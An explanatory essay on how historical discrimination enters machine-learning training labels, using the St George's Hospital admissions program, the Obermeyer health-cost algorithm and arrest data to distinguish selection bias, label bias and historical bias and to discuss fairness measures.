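# Historical discrimination in training labels, and whether models should learn it

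## How past decisions become training labels

Hospitals, banks, employers and universities use statistical models to help decide whom to treat, lend to, hire or admit. Developers train these models on records of past cases to predict a value for each case, such as "hired" or "repaid", which is called the label. Some of those records come from times and places where women or members of ethnic minorities were treated worse than other people with the same merits. A model trained on them can repeat that treatment, even if nobody intends it. This is usually called "biased data", a term that covers several different problems.

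In one of the earliest documented cases, St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a computer program in the 1980s to decide which applicants to interview.

### The St George's admissions program

Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean, was one of the assessors who read applications, and in the 1970s he began writing a program to take over the first round. He wanted to save time and hoped to remove inconsistencies between assessors. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, three-quarters of applicants were rejected in the first round, while about 70% of those who reached an interview got an offer.

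Franglen observed the selectors' decisions over a number of years and adjusted the program to mimic them, according to a report by the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated the school (quoted in Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025, *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*). *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, reported that by 1979 the program's output had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. IEEE Spectrum misreports this as agreement 90 to 95 percent of the time, but two sets of gradings can correlate closely and still differ on many borderline applicants. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

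Part of the match came from penalties for being a woman and for being "non-Caucasian". The national application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. IEEE Spectrum reports that the program took off 15 points for a non-European name and an average of three for being a woman, but the program seems to have added these points instead. In November 1986, Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, came across a colleague using the program and asked to see one application scored twice. Collier (2020) recalls in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* that the applicant scored 19 as a white man, which meant an interview, and 37 as a non-white woman, which meant rejection. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties.

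Collier and a colleague, the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission, which published its findings on 25 February 1988. The Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination but chose not to serve the formal notice that the Race Relations Act allowed. Lowry and Macpherson write that as many as 60 of 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. (IEEE Spectrum gives 2,500 applicants, and *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) applies the figure of 60 only to non-Caucasian applicants.) Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988) records that the school accepted that the allegations were proven. The school revised its admissions procedures and offered places to three people it had previously turned down.

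Accounts differ on how much the school knew about the program's bias. The school told the Commission that it did not know the program contained a racial element. Collier writes that a senior committee had reviewed the program before adoption and seen nothing wrong, and that a junior administrator raised the alarm in 1984 and was told to keep quiet. IEEE Spectrum reports that staff who looked at the program noticed the rules about names and birthplaces, and that Franglen reassured them that the rules came from data on previous admissions and would make only a marginal difference. He was right about where the rules came from. The Commission wrote that the program "replicated the discrimination that was already being practised by the selectors".

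### Features, labels and training

Franglen did by hand what developers now automate with supervised learning, which needs a set of past cases. Each case has features, the facts the model may use, and a label, the answer the model should give. In Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius's example of a spam filter, the cases are a million emails, the features include length, sender, wording and spelling errors, and the label is whether a person marked the email as spam. For a bank, the features describe a borrower and the label is whether the borrower repaid.

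Training then goes roughly like this:

- The model starts with arbitrary weights, the numbers that set how much each feature counts.
- It produces an answer for every past case.
- A formula called the loss measures how far those answers are from the labels.
- An algorithm nudges the weights to make the average loss smaller, and repeats until it stops improving.

The developer can easily predict the unknown label of a new case by entering its features into the model.

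At St George's, the features came from the application form and the labels were the panel's gradings. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes the old admission files as the program's training data. The analogy is fair but slightly overstates what the software did, because Franglen deliberately added the penalties himself to make the output more like the panel's. A modern training algorithm would find them in the data without anyone entering them, and perhaps without anyone noticing.

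A model trained on the panel's decisions would find the penalties because they improve the fit. Suppose Franglen had written a second program that was identical but left the penalties out. If the panel's own penalties were about as heavy as the program's, the second program would have disagreed with the panel over the applicants it turned away for their name or sex. On the figures above, that is up to 60 people in 2,000, or 3%. The disagreement would be larger if the number of interviews was fixed, since each of the 60 would then have displaced someone the panel did invite. The fairer program would therefore have scored worse in the 1979 comparison. Training cannot separate a selector's good judgement from their prejudice, because both appear only as regularities in the labels, so a model that reproduces the labels perfectly reproduces both.

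Testing doesn't catch this either, because developers normally test a model on past cases held back from training, and the same selectors labelled those cases. *Big Data, Data Science, and Civil Rights* (Barocas, Bradley and colleagues, 2017) reports that some researchers doubt whether such tests can measure fairness at all, because bias may run deep in both the training and test data.

### What a label stands for

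St George's presumably wanted to know who would make a good medical student, not whom its panel would have picked. The target construct is what the user of a model really wants to know. It is usually something nobody can record directly, such as ability, diligence or medical need, so the label only stands in for it. Barocas and colleagues likewise describe labels as "ground truth or proxies for it".

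Two main kinds of label stand in for the target construct. A decision label records what a decision-maker did, such as inviting, rejecting or arresting someone, or referring them to a specialist. An outcome label records what happened afterwards, such as whether the person passed the exam, repaid the loan or came back to hospital. The panel's gradings were decision labels, and there is some evidence that they reflected ability badly. Younge reports that 37% of the non-Caucasian students at St George's had got in through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill leftover places once exam results are out, compared with 11% of the Caucasian students. The students admitted this way had the grades for a place. According to Younge, the school failed to see its problem because enough minority students came in through clearing to make the student body look mixed.

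Decision labels can come from the public as well as from officials. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe a 2013 finding that Google showed more advertisements hinting at an arrest record when people searched for African-American-sounding names than for white-sounding ones. Presumably the system had learnt which advertisements got the most clicks. If so, each click served as a decision label, and the prejudice came from the people searching.

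Outcome labels are often better than labels taken from past decisions, but somebody still has to choose the outcome. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, and so live further from work and depend more on unreliable transport, this definition puts them at a disadvantage even when they outperform their colleagues at everything else. Every entry in the attendance log may be correct, but punctuality is a poor measure of how well someone does the job.

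Outcomes also depend on earlier decisions. Barocas and colleagues describe a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It worked well in most situations, but it recommended sending patients with asthma home, although asthma puts them at high risk. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records as having needed further care. This case involved no discrimination, but the label partly reflected the hospital's treatment decisions, which made asthma look like a sign of low risk.

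### Why deleting the column is not enough

Sex and race are protected attributes, meaning characteristics on which the law normally forbids discrimination. Deleting the column that records sex does not fix a model that penalises women, because other features still carry the information, as Ferrara (2026) explains in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*. Researchers call this approach "fairness through unawareness". A feature, or combination of features, from which one can guess the protected attribute is a proxy for it.

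St George's shows this clearly, since its data never had a race column and surname and birthplace acted as proxies for it. *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* gives an applicant's first name as an example of a proxy for sex. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius sketch a less obvious case, in which three facts that don't appear to be about race together predict skin colour: 90% of the people who drive a certain model of car, live in a certain postal area and were born between 1981 and 1987 have dark skin.

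Suppose a panel adds three penalty points for being a woman and otherwise judges on academic record alone. A developer deletes the sex column but keeps one that shows whether the applicant went to a girls' school. Everyone from a girls' school is a woman, and so are 40% of the other applicants. Assume that academic records don't differ between the two groups. The average penalty is then 3 points for applicants from girls' schools and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 points for the rest. The model that best fits the labels will therefore add 1.8 penalty points for having attended a girls' school, although the panel never considered schools. Women from other schools are now treated the same as men with the same academic record, so deleting the column does some good. But each further feature that helps distinguish women from men lets the model recover more of the penalty, and if the features together identify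 sex without error, the model reproduces the full three points.

Proxies vary in how much they reveal about a protected attribute. *Observing and Recommending from a Social Web with Biases* (Staab, Stalla-Bourdillon and Carmichael, 2016) cites work by Michal Kosinski and colleagues that reliably predicted gender and ethnicity from people's Facebook Likes. A proxy can even fit the decisions better than the attribute itself does. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* (McManus, Richards and colleagues, 1995), which followed applicants to all 28 medical schools in the United Kingdom, found that having a European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did. This makes sense if selectors were reacting to the names they saw on application forms.

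*Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* collects cases where removing information reduced bias. For example, stripping gendered language from clinical notes reduced gender bias in models that classify the notes, without reducing accuracy. But we can't assume that removal has worked, because a formally "race-blind" decision procedure can still favour one group over similarly qualified members of another. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) sets out to quantify this kind of disparity.

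### Two ways to measure the result

Checking whether a deletion worked requires a measure of fairness, and two are especially common. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a medical school, and 40 of each would make good doctors.

Demographic parity (also called statistical or group parity) requires a model to make favourable predictions at the same rate for every group. If the model picks 30% of the men and 20% of the women, it misses parity by 10 percentage points.

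The equal opportunity difference is the gap between groups in the share of truly positive cases that the model predicts as positive. If 40 men and 40 women would make good doctors, and the model picks 28 of those men and 18 of those women, the shares are 70% and 45%, and the difference is 25 percentage points.

Demographic parity and equal opportunity difference can give different results. If only 20 of the women had been suited to medicine, a flawless model would have picked 40 men and 20 women, badly failing demographic parity but with an equal opportunity difference of zero. For this reason, Barocas and colleagues warn that unequal selection rates may reflect either a biased process or a real difference in the qualities an employer legitimately wants, and that it can be very hard to tell which.

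Equal opportunity therefore looks like the more sensible measure, but it requires knowing which cases are *truly* positive. In practice the developer takes this from the label, which is a serious weakness when the data is historical. Suppose a model copies the St George's panel exactly, and the developer treats everyone the panel approved as truly positive. The model approves 100% of the men and 100% of the women the panel approved. Its equal opportunity difference is zero, a perfect result, even though every penalty is still in place and demographic parity would have shown a gap.

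Both measures also require knowing who belongs to which group, and St George's did not collect its applicants' ethnicity. Lowry and Macpherson note that 12% of its students had non-European-sounding names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School, so it looked better than its neighbours. These figures are hard to interpret without the corresponding share among applicants. Detecting discrimination therefore required recording applicants' race, even though the obvious remedy would be to remove it from the data. The Commission recommended that the national form ask about racial origin, and the admissions bodies began monitoring in 1990.

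The fault in the St George's record is fairly clearly label bias, because the panel's gradings departed from merit differently for different groups. Other records are harder to diagnose. Some leave out part of the population (selection bias), and some are entirely accurate about a world that was itself unfair. The kind of fault affects what a developer can do about it, but it does not settle whether a model should learn a discriminatory relationship that was real. Being a woman or having a non-European name caused applicants to St George's in 1982 to have a lower chance of an interview. A historian of the school would want a model of its admissions to include that effect, but the question is harder for a school using the model to choose next year's students.

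## Skewed samples, biased labels and accurate records of an unjust world

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) uses two invented cases to show why "biased data" is too vague a diagnosis to act on. In the first, an engineer finds that her program for detecting smiles in photographs misses women's smiles more often than men's. She collects many more photographs of women and the program improves, because the original set included too few. In the second, her colleague has a model that predicts whether job candidates are suitable, based on ratings that people gave to earlier candidates, and it seldom picks women. He collects many more rated women and nothing changes. His data already covered plenty of women, but the ratings recorded the raters' opinions instead of the candidates' qualifications, and new ratings from the same source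 repeated the fault.

A record can be complete and correct and still reflect discrimination, as when it shows few women in a profession because a law or custom kept them out. More data or more accurate labels would not change such a record. Selection bias concerns who is in the data, label bias concerns what is recorded about them, and historical bias concerns the world the data describe.

### Selection bias

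Selection bias occurs when the people in the data are not a fair sample of the people the model will score, even if every recorded value is correct.

In the mildest form of skew, the data include too few members of a group, but those included are a random sample of it. Suppose a firm's archive keeps every man's application and a random tenth of the women's. The women's hiring rate in the archive will be about right but less certain. If the firm hired 500 of 1,000 women, a random hundred of their files will usually show a rate between 40% and 60%. Suresh and Guttag point out that a model can do badly for a small group even when the sampling is perfect, since a group that makes up 5% of the population also makes up 5% of a fair sample. Their example of under-representation is ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled images, of which about 45% come from the United States and 2.1% from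 India. A model trained on them recognised some categories, such as "bridegroom", less well in photographs from India or Pakistan.

A skewed sample is worse when the chance of entering the data depends on the label. The Dutch tax administration, which used a model to choose which recipients of childcare benefit to audit, falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud. The model's data relied heavily on tips from citizens. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2023), in *How to be fair?*, think it plausible that Dutch people reported foreigners more readily than compatriots who had done the same thing. If so, fraudulent foreigners were over-represented in the data even if every report was true.

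Favier and colleagues model this by supposing that each person stays in the data with a probability that depends only on their group and their true label. The effect is easiest to see in odds, meaning the number of favourable cases divided by the number of unfavourable ones. For each group,

odds in the data = δ × true odds,

where δ is the chance that a favourable case enters the data divided by the chance that an unfavourable one does. If δ is 1, the group may be too small but its rate is right, as in the archive that kept a random tenth. If the archive loses half the files of women who got jobs and none of the others, δ is 0.5, and true odds of 1 (a 50% hiring rate) become odds of 0.5 (a 33% hiring rate).

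A third form affects outcome labels in particular. A bank finds out whether someone repays only if it lends to them, and a medical school sees exam results only for the students it admits. Suresh and Guttag mention medical data that exist only for patients whom somebody considered ill enough to screen. Such records give no direct evidence about the people who were turned away, and the people who got through may be unusual. Suppose loan officers refuse most low-income applicants but accept a few who impress them at interview. If the officers judge well, the low-income borrowers on file will repay reliably, and a model trained without the interview notes will overestimate how likely low-income applicants in general are to repay.

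Discrimination can even make the group it harms look better in this kind of data. If the bank lends to men with at least a 70% chance of repaying but requires 85% from women, the women it lends to will probably repay more often than the men. Their repayment rate is weak evidence about women as a whole, because the bank never lent to the ones between 70% and 85%.

### Label bias

Label bias occurs when the recorded label departs from the target construct in a way that differs between groups. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, describe three ways it comes about:

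- The label stands for something other than what the user wants to know, as when a college treats grades as "success".
- The label stands for the right thing but the instrument works worse for some people. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, missed dangerously low levels about three times as often in Black patients as in white ones.
- A person supplies the label and judges one group more harshly, as the panel at St George's did.

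School discipline is another example of harsh judgement. Hinnefeld, Cooman and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias*, cite research which found that Black and Latino children in the United States are more likely than white children to be suspended or expelled for similar behaviour. Suspension records are therefore a biased label for misbehaviour.

Li and colleagues also give a formula, under which label bias exists if the probability that the recorded label equals the true one differs between one group and everyone else. The formula misses a case that their verbal definition covers. Suppose a panel judges 1,000 men and 1,000 women, half of each qualified. It accepts 100 unqualified men, rejects 100 qualified women and judges everyone else correctly. The labels are right for 90% of each sex, so there is no label bias under the formula, although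 every mistake favours men. It is better to count wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances separately.

In their flip model, Favier and colleagues start from a fair world, a hypothetical undistorted distribution that nobody can observe, and ask how bias would change it. Label bias reverses each person's true label with a probability that depends only on their group and that label. The rest of their data stays the same.

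Take women with a given set of features, and let *p* be the share of them who have a favourable label in the fair world. Let *r* be the chance that a favourable label flips to unfavourable, and *u* the chance that an unfavourable one flips to favourable. The favourable labels on record then consist of true ones that survived, *p*(1 − *r*), and false ones, (1 − *p*)*u*. Adding them gives

recorded rate = *u* + (1 − *r* − *u*) × *p*.

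This is a straight line in *p*, and since *r* and *u* are the same for all women, the same line applies whatever their features. With *r* at 40% and *u* at zero, a fair rate of 90% appears as 54%, and a fair rate of 50% appears as 30%. Better-qualified women still have higher recorded rates than less-qualified women, as long as *r* and *u* add up to less than 1. Anyone who knew *r* and *u* could invert the formula to recover the fair rates, but the data do not contain *r* or *u*.

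Purely random error in a yes/no label does not average out with more data. Under the formula, if 10% of all labels flip, regardless of group, a true rate of 50% stays at 50%, but a true rate of 20% becomes 26%. Suresh and Guttag write that purely random error averages out with enough data, which can be true for a numerical label such as cost.

The model's main weakness is its assumption that, within a group, a person's features don't affect the chance that their label is flipped. Favier and Calders call this unrealistic in *How to be Fair?*, a later discussion of the same work. A person with a foreign-sounding name may get more rejections than a compatriot whose name is common locally, so the chance of a flip depends on the name as well as the group.

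### Historical bias

Suresh and Guttag write that historical bias arises "even if the data is perfectly measured and sampled", because the problem lies in the world the data describe. In 2018, 5% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies were women. An image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have matched this figure, but Google changed its results to show more women.

Nothing inside such a dataset is wrong, so calling it biased takes a judgement about how the world should have been. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) makes this explicit by defining historical bias as a relevant variable that depends on a sensitive characteristic "but in principle it should not". People will disagree about what should hold in principle. Nobody thinks that the difference between men's and women's rates of breast cancer is a bias, and most people would think so of a gap in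 literacy between girls who could go to school and girls who could not. (The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman draws a related line, between injustices that make data inaccurate and injustices that data record accurately.)

Suresh and Guttag's definition covers more than discrimination. They suggest that even a perfect measure of crime might reflect the historical causes of higher crime in poorer neighbourhoods. The important cases for deciding whether a model should learn a discriminatory pattern are those where discrimination itself produced the gap.

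### Three histories behind one hiring rate

The definitions are clear enough on paper, but the three faults can leave almost identical traces. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a firm, 500 of each are qualified, and the firm hires everyone who is qualified. A correct record shows a hiring rate of 50% for both sexes. Now let the women's recorded rate fall to 30% in three different ways:

- **Lost files.** The firm hires fairly, but an archivist later loses the files of 286 women who got jobs.
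- **Unfair rejections.** Managers turn down 40% of the qualified women, which is 200 people.
- **Training ban.** A law kept women out of most training courses, so only 300 of the 1,000 women are qualified. The firm hires all 300.

| History | Women on file | Women hired | Hiring rate | Qualified women on file | Share of them hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost files | 714 | 214 | 30% | 214 | 100% |
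| Unfair rejections | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 500 | 60% |
| Training ban | 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 300 | 100% |

An analyst who has only each applicant's sex and whether they got the job cannot distinguish the unfair rejections from the training ban, because both give exactly the same counts. The lost files leave fewer women in the data, but only someone who knows that 1,000 applied could notice. To anyone else, it looks as though 714 women applied and the firm hired 214.

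A column that records qualifications exposes the unfair rejections, because it shows 200 qualified women without jobs. It does not separate the other two histories, because in both, 30% of the women on file are qualified and all of the qualified women got jobs. Telling them apart requires a number from outside the file, such as how many women applied or how many completed the training.

The column also has to be reliable and cover everything the job requires. If the managers filled it in themselves and wrote "unqualified" beside the 200 women they turned down, the unfair rejections would look the same as the effects of the training ban. If the column left out a relevant qualification that the women lacked, a firm that had rejected them fairly would appear to have discriminated.

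Real archives can easily contain all three faults. If a milder ban leaves 400 qualified women, managers reject 80 of them, and the archivist loses the files of 29 women who got jobs, then 291 of the 971 women still on file have jobs, which is again 30%.

### What more columns can rule out

A richer dataset helps somewhat. Favier and colleagues ask whether a particular kind of bias, acting on a particular fair world, could have produced a given pattern. They consider two fair worlds. In one, men and women receive favourable labels at the same overall rate. In the other, men and women with the same features have the same chance of a favourable label, although their overall rates may differ.

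Their toy dataset has 63 men and 37 women, with each person's degree and whether they got a favourable label:

| Highest degree | Men's rate | Women's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0% | 0% |
| Master's | 75% | 50% |
| Doctorate | 100% | 67% |
| All | 71% | 27% |

At every level the women's rate is two-thirds of the men's. This exactly fits the second fair world, in which degree alone determined the true label and somebody then flipped a third of the women's favourable labels.

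Equal overall shares do not fit the data. Men with doctorates always have a favourable label and men with bachelor's degrees never do, so no man's label can have flipped in either direction. The men's 71% must therefore be their true share, and in this fair world the women's as well. But 67% of the women with doctorates kept a favourable label, so flipping removed at most a third of such labels among women. Their true share can then be at most 27% divided by two-thirds, or about 41%. Flipping cannot explain the gap between that and 71%, unless every man's label is the reverse of the truth, which is absurd.

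This is a real result because the data alone rule out an explanation. Favier and Calders also write that in three of their four combinations of bias and fair world, the label rates alone are enough to confirm that bias has occurred. That claim is too strong, because unbiased data can also meet the conditions that biased data must meet. If the job legally required a licence, and the authorities had denied it to a third of the women at every level, an accurate record would show the same two-thirds pattern. The table does not include the licence, so it cannot be used to distinguish a flipped label from a correct one.

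In the fourth combination, the fair world has equal overall shares and the fault is selection bias that depends only on group and label. Some pattern of missing files can then explain any gap, so an analyst who suspects that missing files account for the whole difference between men and women cannot refute that suspicion from the files that remain.

Standard fairness measures don't solve this problem. Hinnefeld and colleagues took data on about 130,000 Americans, each with a score for how likely they were to sign up for a state agency's services, and treated the score as the truth. To create selection bias, they kept 80% of the high-scoring white people, 20% of the low-scoring ones and all the Black people. To create label bias, they gave a favourable label to white people who scored at least 0.3, but to Black people only if they scored at least 0.7. They then trained a model on each version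 of the data and applied six fairness measures to its predictions.

When the researchers gave the two groups the same true rate by assigning race at random among the white people, all six measures correctly showed the least bias in the untouched data. In the original data, where 12% of the Black people and 54% of the white people scored above 0.5, all six showed significant bias even before the researchers added any, and most barely changed when they added label bias. An analyst would need to know the true rates to interpret the measures, but usually doesn't.

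### Health spending as a stand-in for need

Classifying a real dataset can be difficult even when its history is well known. American health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and dedicated nurses. Many health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, software of this kind scores about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used products in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019).

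Outsiders usually see only such software's output, but Obermeyer and colleagues also had its inputs, the label it predicted and the patients' later health records. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically selected patients with predicted costs above the 97th percentile for the program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

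Black and white patients with the same score went on to have nearly the same costs, averaging $5,147 and $4,995 respectively at the median score. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients were in worse health at the same score, with more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure.

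The explanation is that $1,801 less per year is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers point to other barriers, such as transport and inflexible jobs, and to distrust or discrimination in the doctor-patient relationship.

They estimated the effect on the program in two ways:

- **A simulation.** They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.
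- **New labels.** They trained three models on the hospital's data that differed only in the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was the cost of emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up.

The second estimate is a more realistic guide to what a better label would achieve, because the simulation compared patients' actual illnesses, whereas a usable model has to predict them.

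Even if every dollar in the claims data is correct, whether this is label bias or historical bias depends on what the model is for. For an insurer planning its budget, cost is the target construct, so the label is accurate and the racial gap in spending is historical bias, a fact about an unequal health system. For a hospital trying to find its sickest patients, the same column is a biased label. Li and colleagues conclude more generally that the presence of label bias "cannot be determined on the basis of data alone", because it depends on the model's purpose. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, likewise treat bias as meaningful only relative to a goal or a reference.

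People may also disagree about the goal. Obermeyer and colleagues concede that predicting cost was a reasonable choice, since the program existed partly to save money. But they argue that such programs work mainly by preventing sudden deterioration, and that they increase some other kinds of spending. This seems to me an accurate description of a care program, but it is an argument about purpose, which no statistic in the claims data could settle.

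The number of chronic illnesses is also an imperfect label, because it depends on diagnoses, and people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer of them. The Black patients in the study were sicker but made fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year against 4.9) and more emergency visits. Their illness count may therefore be too low, which would make the real gap in need larger than the study found.

The manufacturer confirmed the finding on 3.7 million of its own patients, then worked with the researchers to try a label that combined health with cost. The new label reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients at the same score, by 84%. Even a perfect measure of need would show a racial difference, since the Black patients averaged 1.9 active illnesses and the white patients 1.2. Part of that difference may well come from past injustice, but a model that learned it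 would direct more care to Black patients.

### Arrests as a stand-in for crime

Courts in the United States use software to estimate how likely a defendant or prisoner is to offend again. The label in its training data is usually whether the person was arrested again, but many offences never lead to an arrest. Suresh and Guttag treat this as a clear case of biased measurement, because police watch minority neighbourhoods more closely and the same offence is more likely to end in an arrest there.

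There is ample evidence of this for drug and traffic offences, where police go looking for offenders. Researchers have often preferred arrests for violent crime, on the grounds that police have less discretion over them. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested that idea on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. The study compared how often incidents with Black offenders and incidents with white offenders led to an arrest.

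For murder and rape, police arrested similar shares of Black and white offenders once the researchers adjusted for state. For robbery and assault, police generally arrested a larger share of white offenders than of Black offenders, largely because arrest rates were lower in places where more of the offenders were Black. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into less serious violence against Black victims, or that residents who have been over-policed in the past may cooperate less.

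Arrest data probably overstate Black people's offending for drugs and may understate it for assault. A label that lumps all arrests together mixes errors in opposite directions, and the mixture will vary from place to place.

Police records cannot correct the problem because they omit unreported crimes. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) tries to correct for it in Harris County, Texas, by dividing the number of arrests in each group by that group's arrest rate. A group with 100 arrests committed about 500 offences if one offence in five leads to an arrest, but 400 if the rate is one in four. The estimate therefore depends on a rate that arrest records do not contain.

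Researchers also disagree about what to call this fault. Suresh and Guttag call it measurement bias, while Fogliato and colleagues call it sampling bias. Both can be right, depending on what a row of the dataset stands for. A list of arrested people that is supposed to represent offenders has selection bias, because it leaves out the offenders who weren't caught. A file on everyone released from prison, with a column for re-arrest, leaves nobody out but has label bias, because some of the people marked "no" did offend again.

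### Two assumptions that fill the gap

Developers who cannot tell which fault their data has usually rely on an assumption, often an unstated one. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) sets out the two most common assumptions. It distinguishes the "construct space", what a decision-maker wants to know about people, from the "observed space", what the data show. For example, a college might want to know how much grit an applicant has, but have only the applicant's answers to a questionnaire about it.

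The first assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that people who differ by a certain amount in the construct space differ by nearly the same amount in the data. An admissions office that accepts it can trust some combination of grades and test scores to rank applicants correctly.

The rival assumption is "we're all equal", which holds that the groups have nearly the same distribution in the construct space. Any substantial gap in the data must then come from faulty observation. Friedler and colleagues cite research that verbal questions in the SAT, an American college admissions test, worked differently for African-American students, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of their ability. (Favier and colleagues use the same phrase for their second fair world, where people with the same *features* have equal chances. That is a different assumption, and it allows the groups to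 differ overall.)

For the firm with the 30% hiring rate, "what you see is what you get" implies that fewer women were qualified, which is true only under the training ban. "We're all equal" implies that at least 200 qualified women do not appear as qualified in the record. That is true for both the lost files and the unfair rejections, but the assumption doesn't distinguish between them. Both assumptions can be wrong at once. If 400 women were qualified and managers turned down 100 of them, there was a real gap and the record exaggerated it.

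Wrongly assuming either that groups are equal or that they differ harms people. Friedler and colleagues prove that treating the groups alike is non-discriminatory if they are equal. If they are not, the same procedure disadvantages members of the group that would have performed better.

They also allow a second reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups may differ but the decision-maker should treat them as if they did not, because the difference comes from circumstances outside people's control, such as a bad local school. They merge the two readings because the mathematics is the same, but separating them is more useful when diagnosing a dataset. The first reading is a factual claim that evidence could refute, and it is false under the training ban. An employer who knows that fewer women had the training could still accept the second, because it is a moral claim.

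Whether two groups appear equal can depend on when they are compared. The women under the ban may have had the same potential as the men at birth but fewer qualifications at 25. A college that selects for achievement at the time of admission and one that selects for innate potential could therefore agree on all the facts about the same applicants and still make different assumptions.

### Evidence from outside the data

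Answering some of these questions requires new data. In an audit study, researchers send decision-makers applications that differ only in a signal of group membership. At the firm in the example, such a study would reveal the unfair rejections, because qualified men would always get an offer and qualified women would get one 60% of the time. In the lost-files and training-ban cases, it would find no difference between men and women.

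Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, suggest a similar test for online medical advice, using two patient profiles with names common in different ethnic groups. They warn that these experiments can underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to change as a name. Audits also test today's decision-makers, who may behave differently from the people who produced the records, and cannot detect discrimination that happened before anyone applied.

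When a label is in doubt, it helps to compare it with a better-measured outcome. The health study used blood tests, which measure the severity of an illness more directly than spending does. For crime, researchers can compare arrests with surveys of victims. Fogliato and colleagues report that the racial mix of violent offenders in victims' accounts roughly matches the mix in arrest data. This is reassuring about the overall totals, but it does not show that each offence was equally likely to lead to an arrest. The new measure must also be free of the old distortion. Even blood tests may not be, because results exist only for patients whose tests somebody ordered.

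When outcomes are visible only for people who were accepted, the most direct remedy is to accept some others at random. A bank could lend to a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay. Suppose the firm gave trial jobs to 100 randomly chosen women it had rejected. In the case of the unfair rejections, 200 of the 700 rejected women were qualified, so about 29 of the 100 would do the job well. In the case of the lost files or the training ban, none would, and the same would be true of the rejected men.

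This method is too risky for some settings. A bank can afford a few extra defaults, but a court can hardly release dangerous defendants at random. Where cases are already randomly assigned to strict or lenient officials, comparing the officials' results gives some of the same information without adding risk.

None of these three methods can distinguish the lost files from the training ban, because the firm treated its applicants fairly in both cases. Distinguishing them requires counting the women on the payroll, which would list 500 if the archivist had lost the files and 300 if the ban had kept women out of training. Evidence that discrimination caused the shortage would have to come from the training colleges' admission rules or the law that barred women from them.

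## What each distortion does to a trained model

Suppose 1,000 women with equally good CVs apply for a job, and 800 of them would do it well. A model that has only the CVs must give all 1,000 the same answer. If it is trained to make as few errors as possible, it gives whichever answer is more common among the labels. With correct labels, it accepts all the women and is right about 800 of them.

Now a prejudiced panel changes some of the deserved yeses to noes. After 300 changes there are 500 of each label. One more change and the model rejects every woman in the group, including the hundreds whose labels the panel didn't change. The threshold is therefore 37.5% of the 800 deserved yeses. If an archivist instead deletes the files of women who deserved a yes, he has to delete 600 of them (75%) to reach a tie, with 200 of each label left. Flipping a label has twice the effect of deleting a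 file because it removes a yes and adds a no. Deleting women's files at random doesn't change the model's decisions, because about 80% of the remaining labels are still yeses.

More generally, if a share *p* of the group deserves a yes, the model starts rejecting everyone once flips exceed 1 − 1/(2*p*) of the deserved yeses, or deletions exceed 2 − 1/*p*:

| Share who deserve a yes | Flips needed | Deletions needed |
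|---|---|---|
| 95% | 47% | 95% |
| 80% | 37.5% | 75% |
| 60% | 17% | 33% |
| 52% | 4% | 8% |

The share of applicants with a given CV who deserve a yes depends largely on how informative CVs are. If CVs track ability closely, almost everyone with an excellent CV deserves a yes, and only an enormous distortion can reverse the model's answer. If CVs are weak evidence of ability, the share may be close to half, and a small distortion is enough to reverse the answer.

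The tipping point matters only for a model that outputs a plain yes or no. Many models instead output a score, and the employer picks from the top of the list. Even mild label bias changes these scores. Flipping 20% of the women's deserved yeses to noes lowers their score from 80% to 64%, so a man with a 70% chance of doing the job well now ranks above them. Deleting those files instead does less harm, lowering the women's score only to 76%.

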